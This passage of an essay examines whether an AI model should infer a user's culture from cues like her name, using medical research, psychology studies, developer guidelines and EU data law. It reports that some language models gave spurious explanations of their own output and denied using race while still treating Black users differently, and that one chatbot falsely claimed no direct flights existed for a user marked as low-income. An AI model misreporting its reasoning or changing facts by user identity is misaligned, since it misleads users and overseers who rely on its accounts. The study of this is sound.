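American medicine faced the same choice between inferring and asking. In the 1990s, national bodies called on medical schools to prepare doctors for an increasingly diverse population, and one response was to teach what patients from different groups tend to believe. *Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence* (Tervalon and Murray-García, 1998) describes how this knowledge can mislead. A doctor heard a Latina patient moaning a few hours after surgery and remarked to the nurse that the patient seemed to be in a lot of pain. The nurse dismissed this because she had taken a course on cross-cultural medicine and "knew" that Hispanic patients exaggerate their pain.

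Tervalon and Murray-García propose cultural humility as a better goal than cultural competence. They want doctors to keep examining their own assumptions, to correct the imbalance of power between doctor and patient, and to work with communities as partners. When interviewing patients, doctors should leave room for each one to indicate how much her culture has to do with her illness, if anything. Doctors then don't have to master every group's beliefs about health.

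Tervalon and Murray-García still think doctors should learn about those beliefs. Coining, a Southeast Asian healing practice, leaves linear marks on the skin, and a doctor who has never heard of it might mistake the marks on a Cambodian child for signs of abuse. Such knowledge becomes dangerous when someone relies on it instead of asking the patient, as the nurse did.

In a later critique from anthropology, *Anthropology in the Clinic*, Kleinman and Benson (2006) object to training that reduces a culture to a list of traits, such as "Chinese eat pork, Jews don't." Millions of Chinese people are vegetarian or Muslim, and one of the two authors is Jewish and loves pork. They describe a Mexican man in California whose four-year-old son had HIV and kept missing appointments. The clinicians thought the father must have a very different cultural understanding of the disease, and they asked an anthropologist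 for advice. The father understood HIV and its treatment almost completely, but he was a badly paid bus driver who often worked late shifts and had no time to bring the boy in.

In another of their cases, culture did matter. A Chinese graduate student in the United States, whom they call Miss Lin, abandoned her treatment after doctors told her that she had a depressive and anxiety disorder. Her family attached so much stigma to mental illness that she couldn't accept the diagnosis. She pointed out that doctors in China would speak of neurasthenia, or a stress-related condition, and the clinicians used that label when they contacted her again. Talking to these patients revealed that one had a cultural problem and the other an awkward work schedule, which no one could have determined from their nationalities alone.

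Kleinman and Benson recommend asking "What do you call this problem?" rather than "What do Mexicans call this problem?" A doctor with time for only one thing should ask patients what matters most to them. That supports the question about agreement in Mei's case. But they also advise clinicians to begin by asking about a patient's ethnic identity and whether it matters to her, so they don't consider the subject off limits. A clinician may treat someone for months, and the patient's background could affect many later decisions, whereas Mei has asked for help with one conversation.

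Psychiatrists have turned this kind of questioning into a standard procedure, the Cultural Formulation Interview, which appears in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Clinicians can use it to ask any patient what she thinks the problem is, what caused it, what support she has, how she has coped and what help she wants now. *Feasibility, acceptability and clinical utility of the Cultural Formulation Interview* (Lewis-Fernández, Aggarwal et al., 2017) reports a trial of a 14-question pilot version with 318 patients and 75 clinicians in Canada, India, Kenya, the Netherlands, Peru and the United States.

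Patients and clinicians rated the interview from −2 to +2 on whether it was practical, acceptable and useful. Patients' average ratings were around 1.3 on all three. Clinicians gave lower ratings, particularly for whether it was practical (0.75). The interview took an average of 23 minutes of a 54-minute first appointment. Clinicians needed about 26 minutes the first time they used it and 22 the second.

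These results suggest that people don't mind questions about their background and beliefs when a clinician has a clear reason to ask and puts the same questions to everyone. But they are weaker evidence about the burden of asking than they seem, because the researchers left the two most relevant items out of the patients' averages. Those items were about whether the questions were too personal and took too much time. The researchers excluded them because the answers didn't fit with the other items, and negatively worded items often cause problems in international surveys. The trial also took place in clinics that may pay unusual attention to culture, and it didn't test whether the interview led to better treatment.

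*Patients’ and clinicians’ experiences of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview* (Wallin, Dahlin and colleagues, 2020) reports that 114 patients in a Swedish study gave the core interview an average of 8.3 out of 10. Only half of the patients responded, and those who disliked the interview may have been less willing to fill in a form about it.

A 23-minute interview is reasonable at the start of psychiatric treatment but far too long before a reply about a phone call to a father. An assistant has to get by with one or two questions.

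### When the question does harm

Kleinman and Benson warn that patients can find attention to cultural difference intrusive, or feel singled out by it. Research on Asian Americans helps explain why. In *Where Are You Really From?*, Cheryan and Monin (2005) report five Stanford studies of what they call identity denial, in which other people fail to recognise someone as a member of a group she belongs to. They quote the legal scholar Frank Wu, who likes being asked where he is from but hates being asked where he is "really" from, a question that rejects the answer he has already given.

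White American students in the first study rated photographs of Asian American men as less American than photographs of white men, even though the captions gave American birthplaces for both. Asian American students felt they belonged in America about as much as white students did, but they expected other Americans to disagree. About a third of them said strangers often took them for foreigners or non-native speakers of English, compared with 7% of white students.

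In one experiment, a white experimenter asked some students "Do you speak English?" before giving them a form on which to list American television shows from the 1980s. Asian American students who heard the question spent an average of 3.1 minutes on the list, compared with 1.3 minutes for those who didn't, as though they had something to prove. The question made no significant difference for white students. In another, an experimenter told Asian American students when they arrived that they had to be American to take part. They reported feeling angrier and more offended than a control group, although their average ratings were below the middle of the scale.

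Cheryan and Monin conclude that "Where are you really from?" is offensive, but neither of their experiments used that question. The one that measured offence used a blunter remark. Both experiments were small, with 20 and 43 Asian American participants. The conclusion is still plausible because the question implies the same thing as the remark. Cheryan and Monin suggest asking "What is your cultural background?" instead because it doesn't imply that someone isn't American, but they didn't test that question either.

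If Mei writes in fluent English and an assistant asks whether she would prefer to continue in Chinese, the question may sound to her much like "Do you speak English?", even if it seems considerate to the developer.

One such question may be easy to dismiss, but some users have heard many. According to Resonate's *Over 50% Of Asian Americans Feel Like They're Seen As Foreigners* (2026), a study by the Chinese American organisation Committee of 100 and the research institute NORC found that more than half of Asian Americans are treated as outsiders in this way, many of them every month. Albuja et al. (2019) found evidence that attributing such questions to prejudice is psychologically harmful. Mei can't see why a chatbot asked about her background, so she could easily suspect, perhaps correctly, that it asked because of her name.

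The burden of a question therefore depends on what it asks and who answers it. If a question about origins has a burden of 3 for Mei but almost none for most users, an average over all users will hide the burden on her. At a burden of 3, the assistant should give her a plural answer instead of asking.

Even a harmless question can be unfair if only some people have to answer it. Suppose the assistant takes "Emma" as a sign that the user doesn't come from country A. The chance that Emma wants the family-first reading is then 14%, and guessing has an expected loss of 1.4. If asking has a loss of 1, the assistant should ask both women. But if asking has a loss of 1.5, under the rule it would ask Mei and guess for Emma, treating two women who sent the same message differently because of their names. The developer can prevent this by having the assistant ask everyone who sends that message, but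 it would then interrupt many Emmas whose wishes it would have guessed correctly.

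## How can an AI act on a guess without treating it as a fact?

Using the invented numbers from earlier, an assistant that has read "I have accepted it" gives the decision-first reading of Mei's message a 69% probability. That is enough to start writing a reply, but about three in ten women who sent the same message would want something else. The assistant can allow for them in how it words the reply, how much of the reply depends on the guess, and how it responds if Mei objects.

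### Stating the assumption

The assistant can answer the more likely reading and tell Mei what it assumed: "You've accepted the job, so I'm assuming you want help telling him rather than changing his mind. You could say, 'Dad, I've taken the job. I know you hoped I wouldn't, and I'd like to explain why.' If you want him to agree before you go, I can suggest a different start."

This assumption is about what Mei wants and is based on something she wrote. "Since you come from a Chinese family, I'm assuming you want your father's blessing" also states an assumption, but Mei would have to discuss her ethnicity with a chatbot to correct it.

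Stating the assumption can make guessing safer than it was in the earlier comparison with asking. There, a wrong guess cost Mei 10 units if she missed it and 2 if she noticed and corrected it, and a question cost 1. If the sentence raised her chance of noticing from 50% to 90%, the expected loss from guessing would fall from about 1.9 to:

0.31 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10) ≈ 0.9

Stating an assumption is slightly better than asking about it. But people skim, and if an assistant opened every reply with "I'm assuming", they would soon learn to skip that sentence. The assistant should state only the assumptions that change its advice.

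A model can also state one assumption and act on another. Its reply might attribute the advice to Mei's own words when her name had shaped it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which language models gave convincing but spurious explanations of their own output. The models that recommended different neighbourhoods to Black users also gave unreliable explanations when they denied using race. This evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may do better, but a user cannot tell whether they do.

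The assistant should therefore describe its reply without claiming what caused it. Mei can check "This reply assumes you have decided" by reading on, but she can't check "I didn't consider your name" that way.

### Leaving room for the other reading

The assistant can also add a sentence for the less likely reading: "If his blessing matters to you, begin by asking what worries him about the job, and give him a few days before you talk about dates." Mei can use this without writing back. It is much shorter than a full plural answer but gives less help to anyone who needs it. One sentence would be about right if 5% of users wanted the family-first reading, but it is rather too little for 31%.

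Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, includes a similar case. A business has told Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The business may have cared about formality and not thought about other languages, or it may have wanted English whatever language the user wrote in. Anthropic suggests that Claude might reply formally in both languages, which works because neither version interferes with the other. Mei's two readings are harder to combine, because it is hard to ask for a father's blessing after announcing that the matter is closed.

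The extra sentence can pressure Mei, just as a question with two options can, and it leaves out users who want something else. Starting it with "if" reduces the pressure, as long as the condition is about what Mei wants and not where her family comes from.

### Adapting conventions but not values

An assistant can also limit what a guess affects. Suppose Mei's account shows a postcode in Leeds. The assistant could write, "Have the details ready before you ring him, including the salary in pounds and the price of a flight home. Then say, 'I've accepted the job, and I wanted you to hear it from me.'" The assistant uses the postcode to choose a currency, and it would give Emma the same advice about her father.

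This policy makes sense because a user's country predicts conventions much better than values, and a wrong currency is easier to spot than a wrong assumption about the user's family.

OpenAI sets a related limit on versions of ChatGPT adapted to particular countries, such as one it is piloting for students in Estonia. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that localization may affect language or tone but cannot change "the substance or balance of facts presented". It also says that AI should reflect local cultural norms and values, which is compatible with the rule about facts because that rule doesn't cover values. But Mei's question involves hardly any facts, so the rule offers her little protection.

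Tone can express a value. "I've accepted the job" tells her father about a decision, while "I hope you'll feel able to support me in taking this job" is gentler but also invites him to refuse. So a developer who lets tone vary by culture could unintentionally change the advice. The name-swapping tests described earlier would show whether this had happened.

Some choices, such as whether a daughter should give this kind of news by phone, are hard to classify as either conventions or values. Models also don't reliably apply the conventions they know, as the tests with units of measurement showed. As with any fixed default, a user who wants the assistant to consider her family's customs has to say so.

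### When the user corrects the guess

Suppose the assistant did coach Mei to win her father's consent, and she replies that she grew up in Leeds and that he only thinks the pay is too low. The assistant could answer, "Then you could start with the money, and tell him what you'll have left each month after rent and that you've already accepted." This reply doesn't apologize at length or replace the first generalization with one about British fathers.

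When a user corrects a guess, the assistant has to revise everything that depended on it. If it had suggested speaking to an uncle first because of the guess, it should withdraw that advice or find another reason for it. Small models sometimes kept a stereotyped estimate after users had stated their identity, although researchers could partly repair this by adjusting the models' activations. A note saved before the correction can also bring the old guess into a later conversation.

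An assistant can learn too much from a correction as well. Imagine that it had assumed the decision-first reading and Mei answered that she did want her father's blessing. That tells the assistant what she wants but not much about where she comes from. If it had no other evidence and put country A at 50%, the earlier figures (70% of people there want the family-first reading, and 40% elsewhere) would give:

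(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.64

The chance that she comes from country A has risen from 50% to 64%. An assistant that saved the note "comes from a traditional Chinese family" would record a weak inference as a fact, and could then rely on it when she asks about recipes or holidays. It could instead save "wants her father's agreement before she leaves", which includes only what she said.

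### Letting users see and edit the guess

Users can correct an assumption more easily if they can see it. A panel beside Mei's conversation might read: "Has accepted a job abroad. Father disagrees. Background: unknown." She could change or delete any line.

Chen and colleagues built an early version of such a panel for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open model. The panel shows the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It doesn't cover culture, though some study participants suggested adding ethnicity.

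The researchers trained linear probes to read these estimates from the model's activations, using 13,900 conversations in which language models played users of each kind. Each estimate starts as "unknown" and changes as the conversation goes on, with a percentage showing the model's confidence. The user can click an arrow to set an estimate to 100% or 0%. The system then shifts the activations to match and writes a new answer.

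To change the model's behaviour, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes at a different point in the conversation. They tested both sets on 30 questions for each characteristic, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers had changed as intended. The second set succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions and the first on 80% to 93%. So the direction in the activations that best reveals the model's estimate isn't necessarily the best one for correcting it.

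In the user study, 19 people asked for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chatbot for one task, a chatbot with the display for another, and one with both the display and the controls for the third. They liked the dashboard, rating their wish to see the model's estimates at 6.1 out of 7 and their wish to use the controls at 6.0.

After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. All 19 participants had at least a college degree, probably all of them fell into the dashboard's "adult" category (18 to 64), and 11 were women. Labeling everyone a college-educated adult woman would therefore have been more accurate, at about 86%. Because the participants were so alike, the study can't show how well the dashboard would work for a more varied group. Averaged over the whole conversation, accuracy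 was lower for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

A wrong estimate can still be useful to the person who sees it. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, where the estimate was wrong about the user but matched how the model treated them.

The controls also exposed changes in the chatbot's answers that nobody had requested. When a participant planning ten days in the Maldives set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. In a separate test, the model suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed that there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's status to low. OpenAI's standard for localization might permit the shorter trip as a change in advice, but not the claim about flights, which is a change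 in fact.

Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile". Changing the settings improved her answer, but she had to pose as someone else, and women who never changed them would still get the worse one.

Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's estimates of them, and seven worried about privacy. One participant pointed out that a poor user might not enjoy having to mark herself as poor. A culture setting could be worse, because if the panel showed Mei "Chinese: 80%", she would have to accept that label or pick another, and perhaps neither would fit her.

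The participants were mostly students and researchers with backgrounds in science or technology, and the model was already old when newer ones replaced it in products. In later tests, similar probes worked much less well on real chats than on the kind of text they were trained on, so a commercial version could display high confidence percentages that were wrong even about the model.

Memory settings in commercial products show saved text, not the model's activations. In 2025, ChatGPT users could read and delete its saved memories, and Anthropic gave Claude users a written summary of its memory that they could edit. These settings help when an old note keeps coming up in conversations. They don't show a guess the model makes from Mei's name during a single conversation, so the assistant may have made assumptions about her even if her memory page is empty.

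### What the laboratories say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidelines for their models, and both mostly want a model to act on a sensible guess and to ask when that isn't good enough. Anthropic wants Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. It also wants Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, which in Mei's case favours taking "I have accepted it" seriously.

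Anthropic warns Claude against unfounded assumptions about a user's age, and in particular whether the user is a minor, based on "indirect or inconclusive information". The same reasoning would apply to guessing Mei's culture from her name, though it would be a stretch to call this warning a policy on culture.

Anthropic notes that what people consider appropriate may vary across regions and cultures, and wants Claude to try to represent several perspectives where there is no moral consensus. It hopes that people from many ethical traditions would find Claude sensible and "culturally savvy". It concedes that its approach isn't fully neutral, and aims for value judgements that a wide range of people can feel reasonably comfortable with. This is a kind of pluralism, but it doesn't determine which reading of Mei's message Claude should answer.

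The constitution also suggests a more practical exercise, in which Claude imagines 1,000 different users sending the same message and chooses the best way to respond to all of them. With the invented numbers, about 310 of them would want the family-first reading, so a reply that ignored them would be a poor policy even though it suited most people. Anthropic mainly uses the exercise for requests that could be dangerous, but it works for Mei too. The result depends on which 1,000 people Claude imagines, though. If they are all called Mei, the calculation again includes the evidence from her name.

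Anthropic also gives a test for manipulation, which is whether Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence them. Most developers would not want their assistant to have to say, "I suggested this because your name sounds Chinese." The test is a good reason to avoid covert tailoring, but a model can't apply it to an influence it can't detect.

Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should make a reasonable attempt at an unclear request, stating assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. For fairness, they should handle cultural context in line with the user's stated preferences when it is relevant, and otherwise keep answers consistent across backgrounds. A strict reading would rule out giving Mei family advice based on her name, because she has stated no preference about her culture.

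OpenAI updated the Spec on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. It lists no change to the guidance on fairness or clarifying questions, though it refers to a few other small changes.

These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour, but says it is partly a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly". Anthropic likewise admits that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. The table compares some of these aims with results from studies described earlier.

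| Stated aim | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: state assumptions or ask when a request is unclear | GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low" |
| OpenAI: keep answers consistent across backgrounds | Whether GPT-5.2's advice favoured Black or white users depended on the cue, for at least two of three kinds of advice |
| Anthropic: represent several perspectives where there is no consensus | Claude Sonnet 4 gave competing views equal weight in 5% of replies to personal dilemmas |
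| Anthropic: be honest about its own reasoning | When Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't say race had played a part, its recommendations to Black users still differed slightly |

The comparison is fairer for some rows than for others. Both Claude models came out before the January 2026 constitution, so their results can't show whether it works. Anthropic's guidance on representing several perspectives is mainly about political and social controversies, and it doesn't require giving each perspective equal weight. A reply to a personal dilemma could reasonably lean towards one option if the user's own words did. The result for GPT-5.2 is harder to excuse, because the researchers had chosen questions whose correct answers didn't depend on race.

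### What European law says about inferred ethnicity and religion

Some guesses about a user's culture are also legally sensitive. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing personal data that reveals someone's racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs or certain other characteristics, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Article 9 doesn't list nationality or place of residence, so giving prices in pounds because of a Leeds postcode raises far fewer legal problems than noting that Mei is ethnically Chinese.

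The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-184/20 (2022) that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic. A Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests, and the authorities would have published part of the declaration online, including his partner's name. The Court held that Article 9 applied because readers could deduce his or his partner's sexual orientation from the name. By the same logic, data from which a company can deduce a user's ethnicity or religion may need the same protection as a direct statement.

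In a 2023 case about Meta's use of people's browsing data, the Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The prohibition would therefore still apply if an assistant recorded Mei as Buddhist when she is a Methodist.

Taken to its limit, this reasoning would make almost any customer list sensitive, because many surnames suggest an ethnic origin. Britain's data protection regulator, which applies a national version of the GDPR, has taken a narrower view. It advises that a company isn't normally processing sensitive data just by holding such names, but is if it uses them because they indicate ethnicity or religion. On this view, a chatbot could greet Mei by name, but it probably couldn't use her name to estimate her ethnicity and then change its family advice, unless an exception applied.

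Recording a preference instead of an identity is good design, but the law may still apply. The note "Wants halal recipes" lets the assistant suggest suitable meals without labelling the user a Muslim, but under the Court's reasoning it could still reveal her religion indirectly. Mentioning her diet also doesn't count as explicit consent, because the law requires a clear statement agreeing to that use of the information.

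The GDPR lets people see the personal data a company holds about them and have mistakes corrected. These rights work well for a saved note, but it is much less clear how Mei could use them for an estimate that existed only in a model's activations while it wrote one reply, and that the company never stored or looked at.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveals a characteristic, undoing much of the Lithuanian ruling, but the Commission dropped that change from the published proposal. It did propose a new exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI systems despite a developer's efforts to keep it out. The exception would be little help to a developer who wanted to tailor advice by ethnicity, because developers would have to remove the sensitive data they found or, if that took disproportionate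 effort, stop it from influencing the system's answers. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it becomes law, and they can change it.
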